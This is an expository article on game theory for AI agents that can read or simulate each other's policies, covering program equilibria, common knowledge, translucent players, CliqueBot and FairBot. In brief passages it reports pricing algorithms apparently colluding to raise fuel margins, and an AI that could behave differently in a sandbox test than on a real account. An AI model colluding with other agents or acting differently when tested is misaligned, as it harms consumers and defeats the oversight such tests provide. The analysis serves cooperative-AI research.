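# Equilibrium play among AI agents that can inspect each other's policies

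## Policies, inspection and equilibrium

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) point out in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* that most game theorists have had human players in mind, or firms and countries whose decisions humans make. Such players can watch an opponent and guess the next move, but they cannot directly inspect how the opponent decides. An AI agent can sometimes read another agent's code, or run a copy of it on a test case, before the two interact. Research on this possibility began in the 1980s. It asks whether agents with such access settle into stable behaviour, and whether they do better than players without it.

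### Games and equilibria

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that represents how much the player values the outcome. It need not be money, and it can reflect concern for others.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions from what it has observed. Game theorists more often say "strategy", and Kovařík and colleagues use the two words interchangeably. For an agent that acts once and sees nothing beforehand, the policy is a choice of action or a set of probabilities over actions. A pure policy puts all the probability on one action, while a mixed policy spreads it over several. Sometimes only a mixed policy is safe. In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. A predictable player loses to anyone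 who spots the pattern, so each does best to show heads at random half the time.

A best response is a choice that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so nobody gains by changing alone. Matching pennies has one equilibrium, in which both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed policies are allowed. The definition doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium is good for any of the players.

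### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the one-third rule

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of a bad equilibrium. Alice and Bob each choose to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. Every worked example from here on uses the payoffs below (Alice's first), which are also used in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026).

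| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Alice defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Bob defects, she gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Cooperating therefore lowers her payoff by 1 whatever Bob does, while Bob's cooperation raises it by 3 whatever she does. Defecting is always Alice's best response, and the same is true for Bob, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It gives each of them 0, while mutual cooperation would give each of them 2.

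Now suppose that Bob's behaviour can depend on Alice's. Say he cooperates with probability *p* if she cooperates and with probability *q* if she defects. Cooperating earns her 3*p* − 1 on average and defecting earns her 3*q*, so cooperating is better exactly when

*p* − *q* > 1/3.

Alice does better by cooperating only if switching from defection raises Bob's probability of cooperating by more than 1/3. How likely Bob is to cooperate overall doesn't affect her choice. If he cooperates with probability 0.9 when she cooperates and 0.7 when she defects, she should defect, because her expected payoff is 2.1 from defecting and 1.7 from cooperating. If the two probabilities are 0.4 and 0, she should cooperate, because her expected payoff is 0.2 from cooperating and 0 from defecting. Similarly, a smaller policy change that raises Alice's probability of cooperating benefits her only if it raises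 Bob's by more than a third as much.

The one-third threshold is what a player loses by cooperating divided by what the other player gains, and this ratio varies between games. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine two charitable funds, each run by an AI system and each with $10,000 left to give away. Both funds value work against global warming at 2 units per dollar, and each values street cleaning in its own town at 3. A fund that moves its money from street cleaning to global warming loses 10,000 units by its own values and gives the other fund 20,000, so the threshold is one half.

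Some Prisoner's Dilemmas have no single threshold. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 that many textbooks use, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so the threshold depends on how likely Bob was to cooperate in the first place. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, call it "equal gains from switching" when the loss is the same in both cases.

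### One meeting or many

In a one-shot game the players meet once and choose independently, so Bob's action cannot respond to Alice's. Then *p* equals *q*, and the rule tells her to defect. (Two copies of one program are a hard case, because their choices match although neither causes the other. Philosophers disagree over whether a rational agent should give the match any weight.)

Repetition is the familiar way to make *p* and *q* differ. Suppose that Alice and Bob play infinitely many rounds, each counting for a fraction γ of the one before. Both follow grim trigger, the policy of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever. If Alice keeps to it, she collects 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + …, which equals 2/(1 − γ). If she defects at once, she gets 3 and then nothing. Keeping to the policy is therefore better when γ exceeds 1/3. The threshold is again 1/3 because defecting withdraws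 Alice's cooperation from this round on but loses her Bob's only from the next round on, and a stream that starts one round later counts γ times as much.

A similar calculation works for opponents who react only to the last move. Let Bob cooperate with probability *p* after Alice has cooperated and *q* after she has defected. If she cooperates in a share *x* of a very long run of rounds, he cooperates in a share *q* + (*p* − *q*)*x*, and her average payoff rises with *x* only if *p* − *q* is above 1/3. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, has *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, so Alice does best to cooperate every time. A forgiving version that overlooks seven defections in ten has *q* = 0.7, so she does best to defect every time. *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* (LaPorte and Nowak, 2023) studies populations in which everyone follows one such policy and a newcomer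 tries another. Newcomers earn more than the residents only by being more cooperative if the residents' *p* − *q* is above the ratio of cost to benefit, and only by being less cooperative if it is below.

Repetition does not always help. If both players know which round is the last, they will defect in it, which removes any reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Conitzer and Oesterheld also observe that some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once. Inspection might make *p* and *q* differ even within a single meeting. If Bob's agent can tell beforehand whether Alice's agent will cooperate, and cooperates only if it will, Alice has a reason to send an agent that cooperates.

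### Reading, running and influencing a policy

People can do very little to inspect one another's policies. A person can state their intentions, but nobody can examine their mind to verify the statement, or repeat a negotiation with them after erasing their memory of the first. Institutions can inspect one another a little more. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives the example of a company that reads another company's bylaws.

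Developers copy programs all the time, so, as Conitzer and Oesterheld note, different people may well send copies of the same agent to deal with each other. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, add that a developer can spread the cost of training one system over millions of running instances, and that anyone who has the code can run it many times on different inputs without understanding how it works. But they also wrote, in early 2025, that mutual code-reading had yet to find practical applications and that researchers had yet to study mutual simulation among strategic agents in real use.

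An agent inspects a policy when it learns about the policy by reading or running it, rather than only by watching it play. Influence over how a policy changes is a separate kind of access, which an agent can have without being able to inspect the policy. What inspection and influence involve depends heavily on the kind of agent being inspected or influenced.

| | Reading it | Running it | Influencing how it changes |
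|---|---|---|---|
| **Short program** | Every line is open, and a reader can often prove what the program will do | Anyone can execute it on any input | It stays as written unless someone edits it or it keeps a memory |
| **Neural network with published weights** | All the numbers are open, but they do not show plainly what the network will do | Anyone with the hardware can run a private copy | Retraining a private copy leaves the opponent's copy alone; influence has to go through what that copy sees or trains on |
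| **Model reachable only by queries** | Nothing beyond what the developer discloses, such as the model family | Each query is a run, on the developer's terms | Through the conversation, stored memory, or later training on user data |
| **Two copies of one model** | Knowing that they are copies does much of the work of reading | Each can work out what it would do in the other's place | A shared update changes both; separate memories make them drift apart |

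An agent can inspect another agent's policy by reading it or by running it. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) notes that a program given its opponent's source code must still infer whether the opponent ever cooperates, whereas a simulation produces the answer directly. The difference is small for a ten-line program but enormous for a large neural network, whose billions of weights determine its behaviour exactly but explain almost none of it. In practice, anyone who holds the weights learns about the network mostly by running it.

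An agent that knows another agent's policy perfectly may still be unable to predict its behaviour, because behaviour also depends on the policy's inputs. For example, two copies of a language model may have different private instructions from the people they work for. Each copy then knows the other's policy but not the instructions the other was given.

Running a policy to inspect it can fail to reveal how the policy will behave in real use. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her $100,000 of savings. The company shares part of the source code, and for $7,000 she can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox and see whether it would cheat her. The test is useful only if the AI cannot tell the sandbox from the real account, or cannot act on the difference, and Kovařík and colleagues assume this. More generally, Duclaux and colleagues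 state that if an agent sees only how another behaves on a set of test inputs, the other's behaviour on every remaining input can change undetected.

Influence matters most where agents keep adapting while in use. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms that adjust to data such as past prices, competitors and the weather. Hammond and colleagues report that margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing sellers, and they take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to each other in a way that amounted to collusion. Each algorithm adjusted partly to the other's prices, and this kind of influence doesn't require inspecting anyone's code.

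### Choosing an agent and being one

Once agents can read each other, "player" can mean either an agent or the person or company that chooses it. Most of the theory treats the chooser as the player and uses a model called the program game. Instead of picking actions, Alice and Bob each submit a computer program. Each program receives the other's source code as input and then chooses an action. The game in which those actions earn payoffs, here the Prisoner's Dilemma, is called the base game. The program game is an ordinary game whose actions are programs, so best response and Nash equilibrium apply to it unchanged. A Nash equilibrium of the program game is called a program equilibrium.

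The same conduct can be a best response in the game of submitting programs but not in the base game. Suppose Bob has submitted a program that cooperates with programs of one particular kind, which cooperate in return, and defects against all others. Alice's best response is to submit a program of that kind, because doing so raises the probability that Bob's program will cooperate from 0 to 1, three times the increase required by the one-third rule. Her program then cooperates in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, which is never a best response in the base game because defecting earns 1 more against any fixed action. These results are compatible because Bob's program responds to Alice's choice of program, and that choice also determines her program's action.

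Critch, Dennis and Russell define program equilibria as equilibria between the designers of agents. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) likewise takes the perspective of "principals", the real or hypothetical parties who design policies. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* notes that work on program games does not usually model the programs themselves as rational players.

That is a reasonable simplification for a ten-line program, which has no decisions left to make once someone has written it, but it fits less well with an agent that works out what to do as it goes along. Conitzer and Oesterheld grant that the chooser's view may be the right one for people who build AI systems, since they are choosers themselves. But they point out that it doesn't address how the agent itself should learn or reason, and they would like a learning system that could discover a cooperative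 policy on its own. A language model can be in both positions at once, because its developer chose it and it also chooses an agent if a user asks it to write a program to play on the user's behalf.

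## What agents must know about each other to play an equilibrium

The definition of Nash equilibrium covers what players do but not what they know, so it doesn't explain how two players who meet once would come to play best responses to each other. Game theorists studied this question in the 1980s and 1990s, and their answers indicate how much one agent would have to learn from inspecting another before we could expect the two to reach an equilibrium.

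### Mutual and common knowledge

Suppose that Alice and Bob publish their agents' code, and that each agent privately reads the other's. The programs are now mutual knowledge, meaning that both agents know both programs. But Alice's agent may not know that Bob's has read its code. If each agent sends the other a receipt, Alice's agent learns that Bob's has read its code, but it may still doubt that its own receipt arrived. The programs are common knowledge if everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. The usual way to create common knowledge is a public announcement that each agent hears and sees the other hear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* reports that this hierarchy has become the standard analysis, and that several authors have proposed weaker versions for situations where the whole hierarchy seems out of reach.

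Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) show in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* that two players need much less than common knowledge to play an equilibrium. Many theorists, including Aumann and Brandenburger by their own account, had supposed that an equilibrium requires common knowledge of something, such as the game, the players' rationality or their strategies. They call a player rational if he or she maximises expected payoff given his or her beliefs, and they count any belief held with probability 1 as knowledge.

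If each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others have chosen, then the choices form a Nash equilibrium, because each player's choice is a best response to the others' actual choices. Players need not know each other's payoffs, or know that the others are rational. The result also holds when players randomise, as long as each knows the probabilities that the others use.

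In one of their examples, retold here with Alice and Bob, the two are in equilibrium even though Alice doesn't know what Bob believes or whether he is rational. Each chooses A or B. They get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Both choose B, and each is certain that the other will. But Alice doesn't know that Bob is certain. She thinks there is a ½ chance that he is, and a ½ chance that he thinks she is equally likely to choose A or B. In the second case, he would expect 1 from choosing A and only ½ from choosing B, so choosing B would be irrational. Since Alice is certain that he will choose B, she puts probability ½ on his being irrational.

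### When players know only probabilities

A player often knows how likely each of another player's choices is without knowing which one that player will make. A player's conjecture is the set of probabilities it assigns to what the others will do. Aumann and Brandenburger prove that in a two-player game, if the players' payoffs, rationality and conjectures are all mutual knowledge, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

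To see why, suppose Bob gives some probability to Alice choosing heads. He knows her payoffs, what she expects of him, and that she is rational. So heads must be a best response to what she expects of him, or he would have ruled it out. The same reasoning applies to every choice that either player considers possible for the other. Each conjecture, read as a mixed policy, is therefore a best response to the other.

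The theorem guarantees that the players' beliefs about each other's actions form an equilibrium, but not that the actions themselves do. In matching pennies, each player must believe that the other will play heads with probability one half. Alice and Bob may still both choose heads, and then the player who wanted the coins to differ would have preferred tails.

A player can know another player's conjecture, though this sounds harder than knowing the other player's choice. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows what statistics the salesman has on how customers bargain, and so knows what he expects her to do. An agent that could read another agent's memory might find a prediction of its own behaviour there.

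With three or more players, the conditions are stricter. Payoffs and rationality must still be mutual knowledge, but the conjectures must be common knowledge, and the players must have a common prior, meaning that their beliefs differ only because they have received different information. The prior must also give positive probability to these conditions all holding. Then all the others hold the same conjecture about any given player, and these shared conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

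Mutual knowledge is no longer enough when there is a third player. Suppose Alice and Bob play matching pennies while Carol chooses between West, which pays her 3 if the coins match and 0 if they differ, and East, which always pays her 2. In equilibrium, Alice and Bob each choose heads with probability ½, independently of each other. West is then worth 1.5 to Carol, so she chooses East. But she may have information that makes her think the coins will match with probability ¾, even though she still gives each coin an even chance of heads. West is then worth 2.25, so it is rational for her to choose it. Aumann and Brandenburger construct a case like this in which everyone knows everyone's conjectures, and they can extend it so that everyone knows that everyone knows them, up to any finite level. Common knowledge of the conjectures rules out such cases only if the players have a common prior.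 Without one, Carol can disagree with Alice and Bob about how often the coins will match even when all three players' conjectures are common knowledge.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by accident. But Aumann and Brandenburger's examples show that the theorems are false if any one condition is dropped.

### What rationality alone implies

Common knowledge of rationality, without knowledge of choices or conjectures, implies only that players make rationalizable choices, which is a weaker condition than equilibrium. A choice is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the other players that allows them only rationalizable choices. Brandenburger and Dekel, in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (1987), describe rationalizability as the consequence of making the game and the players' rationality common knowledge,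 "and nothing more". Bernheim argued in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (1984) that rationality alone does not require a player to choose a Nash equilibrium strategy. Pearce likewise concluded in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (1984) that rationalizable strategies do not always form a Nash equilibrium.

In the game with choices A and B, Alice may choose A because she expects Bob to, while Bob chooses B because he expects Alice to. Both get nothing, though neither was irrational. In matching pennies, every combination of choices is rationalizable. Alice, who wants the coins to match, can choose heads if she expects heads from Bob. Bob, who wants them to differ, would choose heads if he expected tails from Alice. She would choose tails if she expected tails from him, and he would choose tails if he expected heads from her. Alice can therefore justify heads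 by a chain of beliefs about Bob's beliefs that leads back to her choosing heads and can repeat indefinitely.

The rationalizable choices in a game are those left after deleting every choice that is not a best response to any belief about the other players, then repeating this on what remains. Sometimes only one outcome is left. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two AI agents that jointly provide a service, each choosing a quality from 0 to 7. Each agent's payoff is the lower of the two qualities, plus a bonus of 4 for the agent that chose lower, or 2 each if they tie. Choosing 7 is never a best response, because an agent does better by slightly undercutting a high choice or matching a lower one. Once 7 is deleted, the same reasoning eliminates 6, and so on until only 0 remains. The agents get 2 each, but would have got 9 each if both had chosen 7.

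### From inspection to equilibrium

Rationality by itself therefore can't be relied on to bring agents to an equilibrium. Inspection might supply what is missing, and Aumann and Brandenburger's observation about known choices suggests a short argument that it does:

1. Inspection tells each agent what the other's policy does.
2. What the policy does fixes what the other agent will do in this encounter.
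3. The policy that an agent inspects is the policy that plays.
4. Each agent responds optimally to what it learns.

Therefore, their play is an equilibrium.

The first three premises together imply that each agent knows the other's choice, or the probabilities with which it will choose. If each agent also responds optimally, their choices form an equilibrium. Neither agent needs to know what the other wants or that the other is rational. This matters if the agents come from rival developers who keep their training goals secret.

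Each premise can be false. A network's weights may reveal little about its behaviour, and even a policy that an agent fully understands may depend on a private instruction or a random number. Developers can update an agent after someone has inspected it, and some agents keep learning while in use. An agent may also fail to find the best response, especially if doing so takes a lot of computation.

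### Policies that depend on each other

A difficulty arises even if we grant these premises. If Alice's agent and Bob's agent each wait to find out what the other will do before choosing, neither will ever choose. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the simplest version, in which each program begins by running the other, so neither finishes.

How much this circularity matters depends on the game. Suppose both agents follow the rule "predict the other's action and play a best response to it". In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both defect whatever they predict, so the circularity does no harm. In the game with choices A and B, the agents can follow the rule by both choosing A or by both choosing B, so reading the two rules doesn't reveal which will happen.

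In matching pennies, two deterministic agents cannot both predict each other correctly and play best responses. Suppose Alice's agent wins if the coins match and Bob's wins if they differ. If the coins match, Bob's agent either predicted wrongly or failed to play a best response, since it could have won by showing the other face. If the coins differ, the same is true of Alice's agent. More computing power wouldn't help, because no pair of predictions is correct when both agents play best responses to them.

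Random choice removes the contradiction. When both agents play the game's equilibrium of even odds, each can correctly predict the other's probabilities and still be playing a best response. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) generalises this. It gives the agents access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the behaviour of machines that can also consult it, sometimes at random. Agents that use the oracle to maximise their expected payoffs always play a Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium of the game there is an oracle that leads them to it. The oracle therefore determines which equilibrium they play, and in the game with choices A and B the agents' own reasoning would still not settle it.

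A related construction works for some agents that have to learn about each other by playing. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows that they come to play an equilibrium of repeated matching pennies, although other theorems prove that learning to predict an opponent is impossible under certain conditions. The paper also shows that agents who care little about future rounds approach even odds in each round.

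An older way to avoid this circularity is to let players choose rules for responding to each other. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, trace the idea to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who considered a player who "finds out" the opponent's choice. In the version Howard developed in the 1960s, players could choose a response to the others' actions, a response to the others' responses, and so on up an infinite hierarchy. Halpern and Pass judge that this hierarchy has not proved useful in applications. Programs avoid it because a program can take any other program as input, including one that reads the first program.

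### Which game the equilibrium belongs to

Even if the agents get past the circle and all four premises are true, the conclusion is ambiguous in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because "responds optimally" has two meanings. One is choosing the best action while treating the other agent's action as fixed. Conitzer and Oesterheld observe that an agent can do this without knowing anything about its opponent. Both agents then defect, and they gain nothing from inspecting each other's policies.

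It can also mean choosing the best policy in the program game, where mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium. The two meanings differ on whether Bob's side might have acted differently if Alice had acted differently.

### Players who expect others to notice

Halpern and Pass study this "what if" without assuming that anyone reads code. Standard theory treats players as opaque, meaning that if one changes its plan, the others still act as they would have. Halpern and Pass call players translucent if each believes that the others might detect such a change and react. In their example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Each has to discuss the decision with its board, and the discussion may leak. A firm that plans not to sue must therefore consider how the other would react if a decision to sue leaked.

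The same reasoning can make cooperation rational in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Alice intends to cooperate and expects Bob to cooperate too. She believes that if she switched to defecting, he would notice with probability ε and defect as well. Cooperating gives her 2 and switching gives her an expected 3(1 − ε), so she should cooperate if ε is at least 1/3.

Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, also allow her to be unsure of Bob from the start. She expects him to cooperate with probability β if she does, and believes that he would detect a switch with probability α. If she defects, the probability that he cooperates falls to (1 − α)β. They prove that cooperating is rational exactly when

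*αβb* ≥ *c*,

where *b* is the benefit that a cooperator gives the other player and *c* is the cost of giving it. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the condition becomes αβ ≥ 1/3. This is the one-third rule, because αβ is the amount by which her cooperation raises the probability of his. If Alice thinks Bob is as likely to cooperate as not, her defection must have at least a 2/3 chance of detection. If β is below 1/3, she should defect even if detection is certain.

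Capraro and Halpern wanted to explain why people cooperate in anonymous one-shot experiments, where a player's choice cannot leak to the other player. They suggest that people carry over beliefs from everyday life, where guilt shows and others remember. The formula fits the experimental finding that people cooperate more as the benefit of cooperation rises and less as its cost rises. But it concerns only what Alice believes. If Bob in fact notices nothing, she is cooperating because of a mistaken belief.

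Halpern and Pass then ask what follows if everyone reasons this way. They assume common counterfactual belief of rationality, which means that every player is rational, believes the others would remain rational even if he or she switched, believes the others would believe the same, and so on. This assumption rules out a choice only if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of another choice, with the test repeated after each round of deletions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation survives alongside defection, because cooperating could bring 2 and defecting could bring as little as 0.

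If the players also know each other's actual choices, each must receive at least the payoff it can guarantee itself, which here is the 0 from defecting. A lone cooperator gets −1, so only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain. Also requiring the players to know how the others would react if they switched rules out neither outcome. If the players instead believe that switching would leave everyone else's choices and beliefs unchanged, the theory reduces to ordinary rationalizability, and only defection remains.

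Requiring others to stay rational also limits which threats players can believe. Halpern and Pass describe a game in which two players each announce a number, here 1, 2 or 3. Both receive the lower number, and a player who announced the higher one gets an extra 0.5. Two programs could hold each other at 2 by threatening to announce 1 against any program that deviates. A player who moved to 3 would then get 1.5 instead of 2. But announcing 1 brings the punisher at most 1, while either other number brings at least 1.5, so no rational player would carry out the threat. Once 1 is ruled out, announcing 2 brings at most 2 and announcing 3 brings at least 2.5, so both players announce 3. A short program would carry out the threat even though this lowers its own payoff, whereas an agent that reconsiders when it acts might not.

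### Perfect prediction

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) makes stronger assumptions and gets a single answer for the Prisoner's Dilemma. It assumes that the players are rational and correctly predict the outcome, and that this would still be true if any player had chosen differently. In Halpern and Pass's theory, Alice need only believe that Bob would remain rational if she switched, whereas Fourny also requires that Alice would have been rational in switching and that both players would have foreseen the result. Fourny calls an outcome that survives these assumptions a perfectly transparent equilibrium. The definition covers only choices made without randomising, in games where no player is indifferent between two outcomes. This excludes matching pennies, where a player can win in two equally good ways.

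One finds the equilibrium by elimination. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee 0 by defecting but only −1 by cooperating. No rational player would knowingly accept less than 0, so the two outcomes in which one player cooperates alone are impossible. With those excluded, Alice gets 2 from mutual cooperation if she cooperates and 0 from mutual defection if she defects. She would not knowingly accept less than the 2 she can now guarantee, so mutual defection is also impossible, and only mutual cooperation is left.

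Fourny proves that a game has at most one such equilibrium, and that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. Some games have none. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can go straight or swerve. Both get 0 if neither swerves and 2 if both do. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. Swerving guarantees each driver at least 1, which eliminates the crash. With the crash excluded, going straight guarantees 3, but no outcome gives both drivers 3. Every outcome is therefore eliminated, so the assumptions cannot all be true of this game. Of 12 million games with three choices per player that Fourny tried, about 9 million had such an equilibrium.

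The table compares the accounts on both games, counting only definite choices.

| | If Alice switched | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium of the base game** | Bob would act as before | Both defect | One swerves and the other goes straight |
| **Translucent players who know each other's choices** | Bob might notice, and would still be rational | Both cooperate, or both defect | Anything except a crash |
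| **Perfectly transparent equilibrium** | Both would have foreseen it, and both would still be rational | Both cooperate | None |

Fourny presents the theory as extending Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality", the view that rational players in a symmetric game must reach the same decision and should therefore choose the one that is best if they all make it. The elimination doesn't depend on symmetry, and Fourny also distinguishes it from evidential reasoning, in which a player treats a choice as evidence about what the other will do. *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory* objects to symmetry arguments of this kind because they assume that rational players will choose alike, when that is a conclusion of the analysis. A similar objection applies to perfect prediction. Even if Bob has predicted Alice's choice correctly, it doesn't follow that he would have done so if she had defected.

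Whether he would have predicted correctly if she had chosen differently depends on how he makes the prediction. If his agent reads the final version of hers just before acting, a change in her agent can change what his predicts. If his agent relies on a copy from last month, any change since then doesn't affect its prediction. Fourny suggests that the theory suits machines that know each other's code, but acknowledges that program games don't guarantee correct prediction in every alternative case. How to design a setting that would is left open.

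Inspection can sometimes replace these assumptions with a test. Suppose Alice's program cooperates, and she learns that Bob's program will cooperate with it. Bob's program may cooperate with everyone, or it may be cooperating because it has read hers and found that it cooperates. If she switched to a program that defects, she would get 3 in the first case and 0 in the second. Bob's program cooperates with her present one in both cases, but she can tell them apart by checking what it would do against the defecting program.

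## Programs that read each other's source code

The idea of players that read each other's programs is older than the term "program game". *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces it to the 1980s, when Binmore imagined players as computing machines that exchange full descriptions of themselves before playing. Binmore still thought cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was irrational. But McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates with copies of itself and never with a defector, and Rubinstein took up the idea in a 1998 book.

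Tennenholtz (2004) turned these examples into a general theory of program equilibrium. The theory rests on the principle, which Tennenholtz credits to von Neumann, that a program is both a set of instructions to execute and a file to read. Programs can therefore compare their files, which always finishes, and avoid the endless loop that results when each begins by running the other.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

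The simplest cooperative program compares its own text with its opponent's, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. If Alice and Bob both submit it, the texts match and each gets 2. If Alice submits anything else, Bob's program defects, and she gets 0 if hers defects too and −1 if it cooperates. Bob faces the same choice, so a pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium.

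The comparison also rejects programs that behave identically. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives the example of adding a comment to one copy. The comment doesn't change what the program does, but the two versions now defect against each other. A version in C++ and a version in Python also defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

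One remedy is to give the program a list of acceptable opponents, but somebody has to work out in advance which programs belong on it, and the program still can't evaluate an opponent that isn't on the list. Nakayama extends Howard's program so that it recognises similar programs as well as exact copies. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer instead study programs that run their opponents. These programs respond in the same way to any two opponents that behave identically.

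### What exact copies can sustain

Comparing texts can sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. Tennenholtz proves that if the players can reach a combination of payoffs by randomising independently, and it gives each player at least their minimax payoff, then some program equilibrium achieves it. Economists call such results folk theorems. The best-known ones concern repeated games, where players can punish a deviation in later rounds, but here the players meet only once.

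The proof gives every player the same program. It contains a target policy for each player, along with the policies the others can use to hold that player to the minimax payoff. When the program runs, it compares the other players' programs with its own text. If they all match, it plays its own player's target policy. If one differs, it plays its part in punishing the player who submitted that one. A lone deviator therefore gets at most the minimax payoff, and the target policies give each player at least that much, so no player gains by deviating alone. Punishing may also lower the punishers' own payoffs, but they can't change their programs after submitting them.

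In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the punishment is to defect, and each player's minimax payoff is 0. The target can be mutual cooperation or a lopsided outcome. Suppose the text tells Alice's copy to cooperate for certain and Bob's to cooperate with probability ½. Alice then expects 3 × ½ − 1 = 0.5, and Bob expects 3 − ½ = 2.5. Any other program would get Alice at most 0, so she does best to submit this one. If Bob's probability of cooperating were 1/3, Alice would expect exactly 0, and only below that would she have a reason to prefer another program.

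Letting programs read each other's source code adds equilibria to the Prisoner's Dilemma, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because no program can earn more than 0 against one that always defects. More generally, Duclaux and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the base game in which players don't randomise is also a program equilibrium, because each player can submit a program that ignores its input.

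The requirement that players randomise independently excludes some attractive outcomes. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) describes a game in which two players can each fight or relinquish. Both get 2 if both fight, and nothing if both relinquish. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Ideally, they would toss a shared coin to decide who fights, and each would expect 5. Without a shared coin, if each fights with probability *p*, each expects 10*p* − 8*p*², which is at most 3.125.

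Kalai and colleagues solve this by using the players' choice of programs as the coin toss. In a simplified version, Alice and Bob each pick at random between a program labelled 0 and one labelled 1. If the labels match, Alice's program fights and Bob's relinquishes; if they differ, the roles are reversed. Alice cannot change the odds by picking her label deliberately, because Bob's is random. Both programs fight any opponent outside the scheme, so a player who deviates gets a payoff of at most 2. Using such devices, Kalai and colleagues prove a folk theorem for two players that includes coordinated outcomes. The devices are voluntary because each player can still choose an action in the base game privately, without committing to anything.

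Kalai and colleagues explain why a commitment should depend on the other player's commitment and not on the resulting action. Suppose two shops each advertise an item at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. They therefore require every commitment device to specify an action against every possible opposing device, so that any pair of devices produces a definite outcome.

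### FairBot and Löb's theorem

CliqueBot never predicts what its opponent will do. Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, which does. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can express facts about programs because any program's text can be encoded as a number. In its original form, FairBot has no limit on the length of the proofs it searches, so it is a mathematical idealisation that nobody could run.

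FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, since the proof is easy, and defects against one that always defects, since no proof exists. Against another FairBot the answer is much less obvious. Each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, and neither has any instruction to go first. It seems that each would have to prove that the other proves that it proves, and so on without end. Most people conclude that both searches fail and both programs defect. In fact both cooperate. (Programs that run each other instead of searching for proofs need a different way out of the circle, such as the one in Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018).)

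The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system that includes Peano Arithmetic can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" for a statement *P*, then it can prove *P*.

Löb's theorem implies that a system can prove "if S is provable, then S" only for statements S that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because one would expect a trustworthy system to be able to prove that conditional for every statement. If it could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", for example, it could also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that it will never derive 0 = 1, so it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

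Let *P* be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If *P* is provable, each FairBot finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, so both cooperate and *P* is true. Peano Arithmetic can prove this conditional from the programs' source code. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove *P* itself, so both FairBots find their proofs and cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem shows how the argument avoids an infinite regress. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* outlines the proof in words for two FairBots. It relies on a sentence that refers to itself, which logicians can construct much as programmers can write a program that prints its own text. Let *S* be the sentence "if *S* is provable, then both FairBots cooperate".

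1. Suppose *S* is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that *S* is provable. Combining this with *S*, it can prove that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If the system can prove that both FairBots cooperate, they find the proof and do cooperate.
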